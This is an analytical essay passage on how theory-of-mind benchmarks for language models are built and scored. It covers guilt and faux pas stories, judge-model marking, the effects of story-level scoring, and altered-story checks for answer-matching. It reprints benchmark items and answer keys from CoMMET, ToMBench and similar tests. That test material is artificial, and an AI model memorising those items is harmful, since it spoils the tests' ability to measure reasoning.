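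Leo really has done something wrong. In the story, he "feels guilty, so he puts the sticker back", but none of the seven questions is about his guilt. The text states both what he feels and what he does about it, so the model doesn't have to infer either. The booklet task may explain the omission, since Sotomayor-Enriquez and colleagues list emotions, blame and lies among the concepts it covers, but not guilt.

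A tester could stop the story earlier and ask how Leo feels while Mrs. Green is apologising to Mia. He knows he took the sticker and can see that Mia is upset, but he also has the sticker, which is presumably what he wanted. An adult would probably say he feels guilty, but many young children would say he is happy.

### The happy victimizer

In *Children's Understanding of Moral Emotions*, Nunner-Winkler and Sodian (1988) told children aged four, six and eight about a child who does something wrong, such as stealing another child's sweets, and asked how the wrongdoer feels. Most four-year-olds said he feels good, usually because he got what he wanted. Most eight-year-olds said he feels bad because what he did was wrong. Psychologists call the younger children's answer the "happy victimizer" response.

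This is surprising because four-year-olds generally know that stealing is wrong and that it hurts the victim. Arsenio and Kramer (1992), in *Victimizers and Their Victims*, asked children of the same three ages about both people in the story. The children expected the victim to feel bad, but often said at first that the wrongdoer would feel good. When the researchers asked whether he might feel anything else, the older children tended to add a bad feeling, but few four-year-olds did. Some of the apparent change with age may therefore depend on whether the tester accepts the first answer.

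Children's answers also depend on whose feelings the question is about. In *The Multifaceted Phenomenon of "Happy Victimizers"*, Keller, Lourenço and colleagues (2003) asked children to imagine doing the wrong thing themselves. The children expected to feel bad more often than they expected the character in the story to. So a child who says that a thief is happy may have some idea of guilt and just be guessing how thieves feel.

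"Happy" isn't clearly wrong, which is a problem for a test of theory of mind. A four-year-old who gives that answer has correctly understood what the thief wanted and that he knows he got it. "Guilty" requires the further assumption that the thief cares about having done wrong, and some thieves don't. In the sticker story, nothing before the line about Leo feeling guilty suggests that he would care.

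A language model will probably answer "guilty" anyway, because wrongdoers in children's stories often regret what they did. This would be answer-matching, because the model could give that answer without inferring what Leo believes about his part in Mia's disappointment.

Questions about guilt are more useful when they depend on what a character has found out. In a story from *Five‐year‐old children value reasons in apologies for belief‐based accidents* (Waddington, Proft and colleagues, 2023), a girl who thinks a boy's picture is her own laughs as she tears it up on purpose. Her laughter looks cruel to anyone who assumes she knows the picture is his, but she has no reason to feel guilty until she finds out.

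Ninety-six children aged four and five heard about two girls who each tore up a picture and apologised, but only one gave a reason ("I thought this was my picture"). The children then chose which girl they would rather help, play with, and trust with a toy of their own. The five-year-olds tended to prefer the girl who had given a reason, but the four-year-olds had no preference. In another version, both girls gasped in shock as the picture tore, and one explained that she had been trying to see it better. The five-year-olds had no preference in this version, presumably because the gasp had already shown that the tearing was an accident.

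The result is fairly weak. The five-year-olds' overall preference was only just statistically significant, and the two versions differed clearly only on the question about trust. But it suggests that some five-year-olds understand that a reason shows what someone believed when they acted, while an apology alone shows only that they regret what happened. In a second study, five-year-olds also distinguished good reasons from bad ones.

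Children may take longer to learn to forgive someone who made a mistake. Waddington and colleagues cite an experiment in which children aged 5 to 10 heard that another child had scribbled on colouring sheets meant for them. The other child had not known whose sheets they were and was sorry. Younger children forgave the scribbler less often than older children did.

### Nick, Ella and the discarded painting

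*ToMBench* has questions about "moral emotions", which it defines as understanding that "negative feelings might arise following a reprehensible action". In one story, James leaves his painting behind after a school exhibition. Nick, who is cleaning the room, thinks nobody wants the painting and puts it in the discard box. Ella knows it belongs to James but doesn't tell Nick, because she doesn't want James's painting to be more popular than hers. Later, Nick realises he may have made a mistake.

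The first question is how Nick feels after realising this. One option is that he feels guilty and anxious because he unintentionally caused someone a loss. Another is that he feels indifferent because he didn't know and didn't mean to. This answer gives a good reason not to blame Nick, but it is wrong because people often feel guilty about harm they aren't to blame for. A model that considers only whether Nick deserves blame could easily choose it.

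However, the model doesn't have to work out what Nick knows, because the question includes the fact that he has realised his mistake. A second question, about how Nick felt when he had just finished cleaning, would test whether it can. The correct answer would then be one of the existing options, that he is satisfied because he completed the task. A model that always gives the most conscientious answer would get the first question right and the second wrong.

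Ella knowingly did something wrong, but none of the four answers to the question about her mentions guilt. Guilt is an option only for the character who meant no harm. The answers for Ella are that she is happy because she dislikes James, worried that he will find out, satisfied that he can't show his talent, or indifferent. Worry fits the definition of a moral emotion, since it is a negative feeling after a bad action, but she could be afraid of being caught without thinking she did anything wrong. Satisfaction fits her motive, and a child who gives the happy victimizer response would expect it. The story doesn't seem to rule out either answer.

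*ToMBench* also includes a question about guilt. Mike wins a piano competition, and his brother praises him. Mike feels guilty instead of proud, and the model has to choose a reason. The best is probably that his brother works so hard to pay for the lessons that he has no free time. Mike hasn't done anything wrong, but he knows his brother has made sacrifices for his success. Another option, that Mike made a serious mistake in the competition and worries that people will discover it, would also explain guilt but has nothing to do with his brother. The benchmark labels this a question about false beliefs, although the story doesn't require anyone to have one.

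Chen, Wu and colleagues tested ten models from 2023. For the whole emotion category, one version of GPT-4 scored 79% in Chinese and 72% in English, and another scored about 76% in both. These scores average seven abilities, including recognising typical emotions and hidden ones, so they are weak evidence about guilt in particular. The team required at least 20 questions for each ability, and in a set of 20, one answer can change the score by five percentage points.

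In one question about hidden emotions, Nana's mother lets her stay up late to watch television but tells her not to let her little brother know. The model has to say how Nana appears on the surface. GPT-4 answered "happy", which the benchmark counts as wrong. In its written reasoning, GPT-4 mentioned that Nana had to keep the secret from her brother, but then ignored this and chose the feeling that normally goes with getting a treat.

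Newer models do better. Tong and colleagues found in *CogToM* that most scores on emotion tasks were between 80% and 95%. Those tasks draw partly on the same test of children's emotion comprehension from which *ToMBench* took its definition of moral emotions. On questions about what characters can see, however, the same models had a median score of only about 20%. Some of those questions also require spatial reasoning, which may make them harder. Still, if the emotion questions often depended on working out what a character had seen, we might expect more mistakes on them. The models may get many of them right because they know which feelings usually go with which events.

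### The horrible curtains

Someone who makes a tactless remark often doesn't realise that it is tactless. Psychologists call this a faux pas, and in 1999 Baron-Cohen and colleagues published a test of whether children can recognise one. To understand a faux pas, the listener has to see that the remark hurt someone and that the speaker wasn't being rude or cruel, but didn't know something that would have stopped them from making it.

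In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave stories about tactless remarks to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA2-70B and 51 people. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her best friend Lisa comes round, says the curtains are horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. After each story, the researchers asked whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have and what it was, followed by a comprehension question. Finally, they asked whether the speaker knew the important fact, such as that the curtains were new. Only this last question counted towards the main score.

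GPT-4 did at least as well as people on the study's other tests, including the Strange Stories, but worse than people on this one. GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, did better than people and had a perfect score in 14 of its 15 sessions. The results were similar when the researchers wrote new stories, in case the models had read the published ones.

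The GPT models correctly identified that Jill would be hurt. When they made a mistake, they almost always replied that the story didn't make it clear whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. Of 349 responses, only two said that the speaker did know. Taken literally, the models' reply is defensible, because the story never states what Lisa knew. But it would be odd to tell a friend you hope she'll get new curtains if you know she has just bought some.

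There were three possible explanations for the models' failures. They might have been unable to infer what the speaker knew. They might have thought of the right answer without recognising it as the most likely, or recognised it but been too cautious to commit to it. To find out, Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every answer right. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, although it sometimes needed a further prompt and failed to recognise the faux pas in about 9% of cases.

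This suggests that GPT-4's low score came from caution. The researchers think this caution may have come from training meant to stop the model from making things up, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Whatever the cause, the original question measured both what GPT-4 could infer about Lisa and how willing it was to guess.

### A model that always says "she didn't know"

In these stories, the speaker never knows the important fact, just as the characters in *SimpleToM* are always unaware, so LLaMA2-70B's success and GPT-4's recovery both needed checking. The researchers wrote six new stories in three versions each. The speaker's remark suggested that they didn't know the fact in one version, suggested that they did in another, and gave no clue in the third.

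People and both GPT models changed their answers to fit the remark. LLaMA2-70B said "didn't know" more often when the remark suggested ignorance than when it gave no clue. But it did not reliably distinguish a remark that gave no clue from one suggesting that the speaker knew. It was probably biased towards saying that people don't know things, which raised its score on the original test.

LLaMA2-70B also said that someone had made an inappropriate remark in every story, including the harmless ones. These are the percentages of responses that said so:

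| | Remark suggests ignorance | No clue | Remark suggests knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 19 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 15 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 71 | 88 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The table also shows a weakness in the new stories. People found the remark inappropriate far more often when the speaker seemed ignorant, so a model could pick out those stories by assuming that anyone who says something hurtful doesn't know the relevant facts. This rule doesn't explain GPT-4's results, because GPT-4 also distinguished between the other two versions, in which the remarks were mostly harmless. But a better test would keep the remark the same and change an earlier event, such as whether Lisa had gone shopping with Jill. If Lisa had helped to choose the curtains, the right answer would be that she knew, even if that made her remark unkind.

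GPT-4 still often expressed uncertainty even when the question was about likelihood. When there was no clue, 42 of its 90 responses expressed uncertainty, compared with 28 of 303 human responses. Uncertainty seems more sensible here, since the remark was written to give no indication either way. When the remark suggested that the speaker knew, 17 of GPT-4's 90 responses still expressed uncertainty, but none of the 298 human responses did. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B never expressed uncertainty.

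### Faux pas tests since GPT-4

The researchers collected these results in 2023, and the models are now several generations old. Later benchmarks have mostly used multiple-choice questions, which hide the kind of caution that lowered GPT-4's score. In *ToMBench*'s example, Xiao Hong wins a writing competition and tells a classmate that his entry was not bad, "just a bit regrettable". The model can answer only that she knows how much he wanted to win or that she doesn't.

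With this format, the older of the two GPT-4 versions averaged 77% in Chinese and 72% in English across all the faux pas questions, compared with 80% for people, who took the test in Chinese. The gap is much smaller than we might expect from the earlier study. This fits the idea that GPT-4 mainly had trouble committing to an answer, although the stories and scoring also differed. Chen, Wu and colleagues also say that models did relatively well on these stories partly because many of the questions have only two options.

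*CogToM* includes faux pas stories in its category of non-literal communication, where most models did well, but it too is multiple-choice. CoMMET's questions are free-form, but they are adapted from the booklet task, which has no faux pas stories, so they don't cover faux pas either. A tester could check whether newer models still give hesitant answers by asking them the original question about Lisa and the curtains, letting them answer freely, and including a version in which Lisa had helped to choose the curtains.

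## How answers are scored and what the scores show

When a model answers the question about Lisa and the curtains in its own words, the answer has to be marked right or wrong. In CoMMET, another model does most of this marking. A model fails the whole story if it gets one answer wrong.

### One mistake fails the story

Chen and colleagues report story-level accuracy, the share of stories in which a model answered every question correctly. If a model gets each question right with probability p and its mistakes are independent, its chance of passing a story with n questions is pⁿ. At 95% per question, it would pass 86% of stories with three questions, like the one about the muddy table, but only 70% of stories with seven, like the one about the gold sticker.

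A story counts as passed only if every answer is right, which makes guessing much less effective. Someone who flips a coin will get about half of all yes-or-no questions right, but will pass a story with three of them only 12.5% of the time. The rule protects less against a fixed habit, such as always answering "no" to the questions about the muddy table.

In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in the same stories. A model that misses the fact that Leo took the sticker will probably get several questions about that story wrong, but the story fails just as it would with one wrong answer. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, its pass rate for three-question stories could be anywhere from 85%, if no two mistakes fall in the same story, to 95%, if every story with a mistake has all its questions answered wrong. For seven-question stories, the range is 65% to 95%.

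Story-level accuracy also makes differences between models look larger. If every story had three questions, a model that passed 90% of stories would answer about 97% of the questions correctly, and one that passed 69% would answer about 88% correctly. A 21-point gap in story-level accuracy would then be a gap of about 9 points in question-level accuracy. Neither figure is more correct, but a reader who sees only the story-level gap may think the weaker model misunderstands people far more often than it does.

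### When is an explanation good enough?

When the experimenter in the booklet task asks why Diana looks in the drawer for her snack, many children say, "Because that's where she put it." Sotomayor-Enriquez and colleagues count this as correct, although it doesn't mention what Diana believes. A child could give this answer knowing only that people usually look for things where they left them.

Requiring a word like "thinks" would not fully solve the problem. Sotomayor-Enriquez and colleagues point out that children may use such words without understanding them. The requirement would also penalise children who understand Diana's belief but, like most adults in conversation, find it too obvious to mention.

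Usually, a single researcher marked each child's answers. Several researchers discussed the difficult ones, and the team later compared transcripts to make sure that the same answer always got the same mark. This makes the marking consistent, but the rules could still be lenient. The transcripts for 171 of the children are public, so anyone could mark them again and count how many of the accepted explanations mention a belief.

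Whoever marks a CoMMET answer has to decide how much of the expected answer a model must give. For Mrs. Green, for example, "she doesn't know Leo has it" might be enough, or the model might also have to say what she thinks happened.

Adults who took CoMMET seem to have faced a stricter standard than the children at MIT. Asked why a character did something, one volunteer replied only, "you mentioned he wants to show his drawing." Chen and colleagues cite this answer as too brief because the volunteer didn't say that the drawing was in the yellow folder. But by mentioning what the character wanted, the volunteer told us more about his mind than a child tells us about Diana's by saying "because that's where she put it."

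Such a rule favours models because they usually write more than people do, and a longer answer is more likely to include whatever detail the expected answer contains. It may also include a false claim, but that counts against the answer only if the marker notices it.

### Choosing a model to mark the answers

To choose a model judge, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mark the same answers. For text-complete stories, these were 2,582 answers by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model that had gone through the stories once with pictures and once without. Any two of the judges agreed on about 97% of the answers. Two people then reviewed 89 "why" answers on which the judges were split, and the judge they agreed with most often was Gemini:

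| | Text-complete stories: 89 disputed "why" answers | Image-dependent stories: 53 disputed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 45% |

(The second column comes from answers by GPT-4o.)

These percentages cover only answers on which the judges disagreed, so they do not measure the judges' overall accuracy. Based on the number of disagreements between each pair, the judges were not unanimous on 114 of the 2,582 answers, or about 4%. Gemini was wrong on 16 of the 89 that people reviewed. If it was also wrong on the other 25, and every unanimous verdict was right, it made 41 mistakes, an error rate of 1.6%. Those mistakes could have changed the result for at most about 5% of the stories. If the unanimous verdicts were right, Claude Opus 4.7 would have made between 63 and 88 mistakes, so the choice of judge could have moved Haiku's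 score by several points.

A majority vote among the three judges would have done worse than Gemini alone on the disputed "why" answers. We can work out from the counts that people sided with the majority in 59 of the 89 cases (66%) and with the third judge in the other 30. On the image-dependent stories, a majority vote would have matched people exactly as often as Gemini did.

Agreement of 97% also sounds more impressive than it may be. If two judges each accepted 90% of answers at random, without reading them, they would still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

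κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 97% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, kappa is 0.83. If the judges had each accepted 95% of the answers, it would be only 0.68. For comparison, *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of how closely model judges match people, found an average kappa of 0.80 between one person and another. So depending on how many of Haiku's answers were right, the judges may have agreed with each other more than people do or less. (People were marking different material in that study, so this is only a rough guide.)

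The main weakness of the check is that people reviewed only the answers the judges disagreed on. All three judges saw the same answer key, so they will probably all follow it even where it is debatable. For example, if a model answered that Mia would guess Tom had muddied the table, the judges might all reject that answer, and no person would review it.

### How marking errors affect the scores

Even a judge with no favourites distorts the scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain this with two numbers: q₁, the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and q₀, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a model's true accuracy is θ, its expected score is

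score = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The first term counts the right answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts the wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time will score 60%, because the judge accepts more of its wrong answers than it rejects of its right ones. A model that is right 95% of the time will score only 87%, because the judge rejects a tenth of its right answers and has few wrong ones to accept. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the two models from 45 points to 27.

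If q₀ and q₁ are known, solving the equation for θ gives the true accuracy:

θ = (score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to mark some of the same answers as the judge. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 such answers are needed to narrow the uncertainty in a model's score to a range of ten points. These answers should be representative of both the right answers and the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues' 89 answers are not representative, because they were chosen for being hard to mark.

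Small marking errors also add up over a story. If a judge wrongly rejected 3% of right answers, a model that made no mistakes would fail about 9% of three-question stories and 19% of seven-question ones. Wrongly accepting answers matters less in long stories, because a model that gets several answers wrong will pass only if the judge accepts them all.

The correction assumes that the judge is equally good at marking every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that if it isn't, using the same correction for two models can make their comparison misleading. He measures a judge's quality as J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. When the model Mistral Large marked answers to biology exam questions, J was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. One biology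 comparison that used a shared correction favoured the weaker model, with high apparent confidence.

Chen and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on answers by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. The similar results for two models from different companies are somewhat reassuring, but neither is a Gemini model, so the check doesn't show whether the judge is more lenient with answers that resemble its own. People could test this by marking a random sample of Gemini's answers without knowing which model wrote them.

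### What models score on blame and lying

The stories about blame and lying, which CoMMET groups as "moral reasoning", separate the models much more clearly than its simple desire and emotion stories do. Judging from the percentages, 84 of the moral reasoning stories appear to be text-complete. Chen and colleagues tested models on these with and without pictures, and LLaMA 4 Maverick's score ranged from 2% to 12%.

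| | Stories passed, of 84 | Accuracy | 95% interval, independent stories | 95% interval, related stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76 | 90.5% | 82–95% | 72–97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 69% | 59–78% | 48–84% |
| Maverick, higher score | 10 | 12% | 7–21% | 4–31% |
| Maverick, lower score | 2 | 2% | 1–8% | 0–19% |

The first set of intervals assumes the 84 stories are independent, but they probably come from only five or six plots, since there are about fifteen stories for every original. The usual correction is to divide the number of stories by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of stories per plot and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two versions of the same plot. Nobody has published that correlation for CoMMET. If it were 0.2, the 84 stories would give as much information as about 22 independent ones, and the intervals in the last column are calculated from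 that number.

Maverick is clearly much worse than the other two under either assumption. Opus's lead over GPT-5.4 is less certain because their intervals overlap in the last column. Both models were tested on the same stories, so comparing them plot by plot would measure the difference more precisely.

A plot-by-plot comparison would also show whether GPT-5.4 makes occasional mistakes across many plots or repeatedly fails the same question. Opus passed 18 more stories than GPT-5.4, and a plot usually has almost that many versions. If every version of a story repeated one debatable expected answer, such as whether Mia is mad at Tom, that answer could explain most of the gap. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published scores can't rule it out.

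### Why does Maverick do better when it needs the picture?

Maverick passes 41% of the moral stories that depend on a picture, but at most 12% of those it could answer from the text alone. We would expect the opposite, because a picture gives a model one more thing to misread.

The number of questions per story may explain much of this. CoMMET's moral stories include simple ones where a child does something on purpose or by accident, and the model has to say whether the act was mean and why. If more of the image-dependent stories are of this kind, they give a model fewer questions to get wrong. If Maverick got 74% of questions right in both groups, it would pass 41% of stories with three questions but only 12% of stories with seven.

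Image-dependent stories have 3.6 questions on average, compared with 3.2 for text-complete ones, so this explanation works only if the moral stories are an exception and their image-dependent ones are shorter.

Alternatively, Maverick may have a specific weakness that matters only in the text-complete plots. For example, if it always left out what Mrs. Green believes, it would fail every version of the sticker story, even if it got the other six questions right. The pictures might also give some answers away, as some did before Chen and colleagues revised them. Maverick's accuracy on each question would help to decide between these explanations, and would show whether it scored 2% because it can barely reason about blame or because it keeps making one particular mistake.

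### The same model in two versions of the paper

Chen and colleagues published an earlier version of the paper with different scores. For the later version, they revised many of the pictures, moved stories from the text-complete group to the image-dependent group, and replaced the judge. The earlier judge was Gemini 3.0 Flash, and people checked its marks.

GPT-4o and Maverick appear in both versions. The percentages for image-dependent moral stories fit a total of 39 each time, which happens to be the number of original booklet stories too:

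| Stories passed, of 39 | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Image-dependent moral stories: GPT-4o | 36 (92.3%) | 24 (61.5%) |
| Image-dependent moral stories: Maverick | 11 (28.2%) | 16 (41.0%) |
| Booklet stories with pictures: GPT-4o | 31 (79.5%) | 26 (66.7%) |
| Booklet stories with pictures: Maverick | 23 (59.0%) | 18 (46.2%) |

GPT-4o lost a third of its passes on the moral stories, though it is an old model and presumably hadn't changed. Stricter marking may explain part of the drop, since both models also passed five fewer booklet stories. But stricter marking should also have lowered Maverick's score on the moral stories, which rose. The new pictures probably affected the scores too. A new picture could lower a model's score by removing a clue it had relied on, or raise it by correcting a detail that had confused it.

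Oddly, in the earlier scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 15 of the same 39 moral stories, half as many as the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. The 15-story difference is about what we would expect if the newer model had started to fail one plot consistently. It might have got worse at judging blame, or it might have phrased one kind of answer in a way that the marker didn't accept.

Marking the old answers again with the new judge would show how much of the drop from 92.3% to 61.5% came from the marking. Until someone does this, the drop is a warning that a score can move this far when the model stays the same. It is larger than the gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 on the text-complete stories.

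### Eight volunteers

Chen and colleagues also gave part of CoMMET to eight adult volunteers, who passed 81% of the text-complete stories and 52% of the image-dependent ones. Claude Opus 4.7 passed more than 81% of the text-complete moral stories, but the volunteers' score covers text-complete stories overall. This comparison is weak evidence that the model understands people better than adults do.

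The unpaid volunteers took the test online. Each got 36 stories and had to type answers to roughly 120 questions, many of them easy for any adult. Chen and colleagues found that some volunteers overlooked details, made careless mistakes or wrote too little, while others read too much into the stories. The researchers describe the volunteers' results as a reference point, not an upper limit on human ability.

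Scoring by story makes these lapses look worse, because one wrong answer fails the whole story. If mistakes are independent, an 81% pass rate with 3.2 questions per story means about 94% of questions were answered correctly. That seems quite good for an unpaid participant typing 120 answers.

The 52% score is much less certain. Each volunteer had 32 text-complete stories but only 4 image-dependent ones, because the questionnaires had two text-complete stories of each kind and only one image-dependent story. The eight volunteers attempted 32 image-dependent stories in total, so the margin of error is about plus or minus 17 points, or more if some volunteers were much more careful than others. A score near 50% could mean that the pictures are hard to read, that the expected answers are too narrow, or that a few people rushed.

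Each volunteer got an equal number of text-complete stories of each kind, but the full benchmark has more of some kinds than others. Overall scores for people and models are therefore comparable only if each kind has the same weight in both.

A better baseline would need more people. Tong and colleagues had 49 people check the questions in *CogToM*, though checking a question is a different task from answering it. It would also help to follow up on short answers. If a volunteer wrote "he wants to show his drawing", the tester could ask them to say more, as an experimenter might with a child. If they then mentioned the yellow folder, the tester would know that their first answer was only brief.

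### Results from newer models

The newest models in CoMMET's results are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, seem to have no published CoMMET scores. The closest evidence is about beliefs and includes no questions about blame or lying.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on stories with up to five layers of belief, and argues that many earlier questions only look difficult. "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has four layers, but if all four people watched the cake being moved and saw each other watching, the answer is the place it was moved to. In *Hi-ToM*, an earlier benchmark, only 3 of the 120 four-layer questions needed a different event for each layer.

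You and colleagues wrote stories in which every layer does depend on a different event. These are the percentages of correct answers when the models answered directly:

| | One layer | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
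| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

The first two columns matter most for children's stories, which rarely go beyond second-order beliefs. Surprisingly, Opus 5.5 got almost a third of the one-layer questions wrong. Four-year-olds tend to answer such a question ("where does she think it is?") correctly about Sally. But the stories in this test contain many more events than Sally's, and the models may have lost track of them.

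The exact figures need the same caution as CoMMET's, because the 200 questions behind each column come from only ten plots. Each plot has ten versions, which You and colleagues told both as a narrative and as a conversation. A model that always gets one plot wrong loses ten points, which might explain why Opus did better with three layers than with two.

People also did badly, getting 33% of the questions right in a small pilot with three of the stories, compared with 56% for GPT-6 Sol on the full set. However, they couldn't reread a story while answering, so the test depended heavily on memory. On four-layer questions, people were right 42% of the time when simpler reasoning could also lead to the answer, but only 7% when You and colleagues had ruled that out.

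The models did much better when they only had to extract information from the story and not work out the answers. In a test by You and colleagues, each model read a story once and listed who had learned what, and who knew that they had learned it. An ordinary computer program then worked out the answers from the list. On the narrative versions, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy rose to 78%, from 58% when it reasoned step by step, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 43% to 77%. Evidently the models could extract much of the necessary information, and many of their mistakes came from combining it. The program supplied the rules for combining it, so the higher scores reflect the combined performance of the model and the program.

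CoMMET's toy-shop story may be easier than its two layers suggest. Leo shouts that he wants the robot and assumes that his mother has heard, so the robot is both what he wants and what he thinks she believes he wants. A model could answer "the robot" to either question without distinguishing them. High scores on CoMMET's second-order stories are therefore consistent with the much lower scores in the table, and a newer model that did well on those stories might still struggle with the tasks in the table.

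## Altered stories as a test for answer-matching

To find out whether a model's answers depend on what a character such as Leo believes, a tester can change one fact in the story so that the character believes something else, then check whether the answer changes. Copies of a story that differ in this way can be called matched versions.

### Four muddy tables

In CoMMET's story about the muddy table, Tom climbs on the table that Mia has just cleaned, and Dad, who didn't see him, gets mad at Mia. A tester could vary which child made the mess and whether Dad saw it happen, which gives four versions. Here is how someone who keeps track of Dad's beliefs would answer "Is Dad mad at Tom?", along with the answers from three simple rules:

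| | Tom did it, Dad didn't see | Tom did it, Dad saw | Mia did it, Dad didn't see | Mia did it, Dad saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks Dad's beliefs | No | Yes | No | No |
| Always "no" | No | No | No | No |
| Dad blames the culprit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Characters never know | No | No | No | No |

The original story exposes only the rule that Dad blames the culprit. The version in which Dad sees Tom exposes the other two rules. The versions in which Mia made the mess expose none of them, because the answer in every row is "no".

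"Always no" and "characters never know" also give the same answers throughout. A tester could tell them apart by asking "Is Dad unaware of who made the mess?", because a model using "characters never know" would have to answer "yes".

A more serious problem is that a model can pass all four versions by using a slightly more sophisticated rule, that Dad is mad at Tom only if he saw Tom do it. This rule takes account of what Dad saw without attributing a false belief to him, much as a child might reason that Sally will get it wrong because she didn't see the move. To detect this rule, the tester needs a version in which Dad is mad at Tom for something Tom didn't do.

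Suppose whoever makes the mess is wearing the other child's boots and leaves them beside the table. Dad recognises the boots and, if he didn't see what happened, blames their owner.

| | Tom in Mia's boots, Dad didn't see | Tom in Mia's boots, Dad saw | Mia in Tom's boots, Dad didn't see | Mia in Tom's boots, Dad saw | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks Dad's beliefs | No | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
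| Always "no" | No | No | No | No | 2 |
| Dad blames the culprit | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Characters never know | No | No | No | No | 2 |
| Dad blames anyone he saw do it | No | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Dad blames the boots' owner | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

Every version now contributes to the test, and each of the simple rules gives the wrong answer for at least one. If a model has to answer all four correctly to pass, guessing succeeds only one time in sixteen.

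A model could still pass by following a longer rule in which Dad blames the culprit if he saw what happened and the boots' owner if he didn't. But this rule requires working out what Dad thinks from the evidence he has, so the model's answers depend on his beliefs. This might be true only in stories about boots. To find out, the tester could change the kind of evidence, for example by having a neighbour tell Dad who did it.

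CoMMET doesn't include a set like this for the muddy table. Most evidence about altered stories comes from simpler stories, in which someone has to find an object or guess what is in a container.

### Models that expect the character to be wrong

In the stories about tactless remarks, LLaMA2-70B seemed to lean towards the rule that characters never know things. *SimpleToM* can't detect this rule because its characters are always unaware. The obvious check is to include stories in which the character's belief is true.

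Kim and colleagues did this in 2025 with reworded stories of the Sally and Anne type, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reprints their results. These are some of the percentages of correct answers:

| | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
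| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

The rows for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, show that with longer reasoning its accuracy on false beliefs rose from mediocre to nearly perfect, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell by about as much, so the average hardly changed. The model seems to have become more likely to conclude that the character was wrong, whether or not she was. A test that used only false beliefs would have shown this change as an improvement.

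This would be obvious if a model had to get both stories in a matched pair right. If each false-belief story had a true-belief partner, o3-mini could have passed at most 62.5% of the pairs at low effort and at most 28.5% at high effort.

More effort doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI's larger o1 improved from 37% to 49% on true beliefs as its effort setting went up, but it still did far better on false ones (97% at the highest setting). Unclear stories could also cause some of the errors. If a true-belief story doesn't make clear whether the character saw the object move, a careful reader may decide that she didn't. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may not share the bias, but a tester can find out only by including true beliefs.

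### The see-through bag of popcorn

The argument over altered stories began in early 2023, when Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed false-belief tests about as well as nine-year-olds. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", giving that word a probability of 99%.

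Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed Kosinski's stories so that the character should no longer have the false belief. GPT-3.5 went on giving the old answers:

| Story | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Popcorn in a bag labelled "chocolate"** | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Chocolate | 98% |
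| A friend she believes has told her it holds popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| **John's cat moves from basket to box while he is out** | Basket | 98% |
| The containers are transparent (a chest replaces the basket) | Chest | 94% |
| The cat is *on* the containers, and John looks around | Basket | 97% |
| Mark tells John by phone that he will move the cat | Basket | 97% |
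| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Basket | 99% |

(The stories in bold are the originals, and only there is the answer right.)

The question about Mark is the most damaging because it is hardly more difficult than the original. Mark put the cat in the box himself. However, the altered story also says that neither man knows what happened while he was away, so a hasty reader might think Mark missed something.

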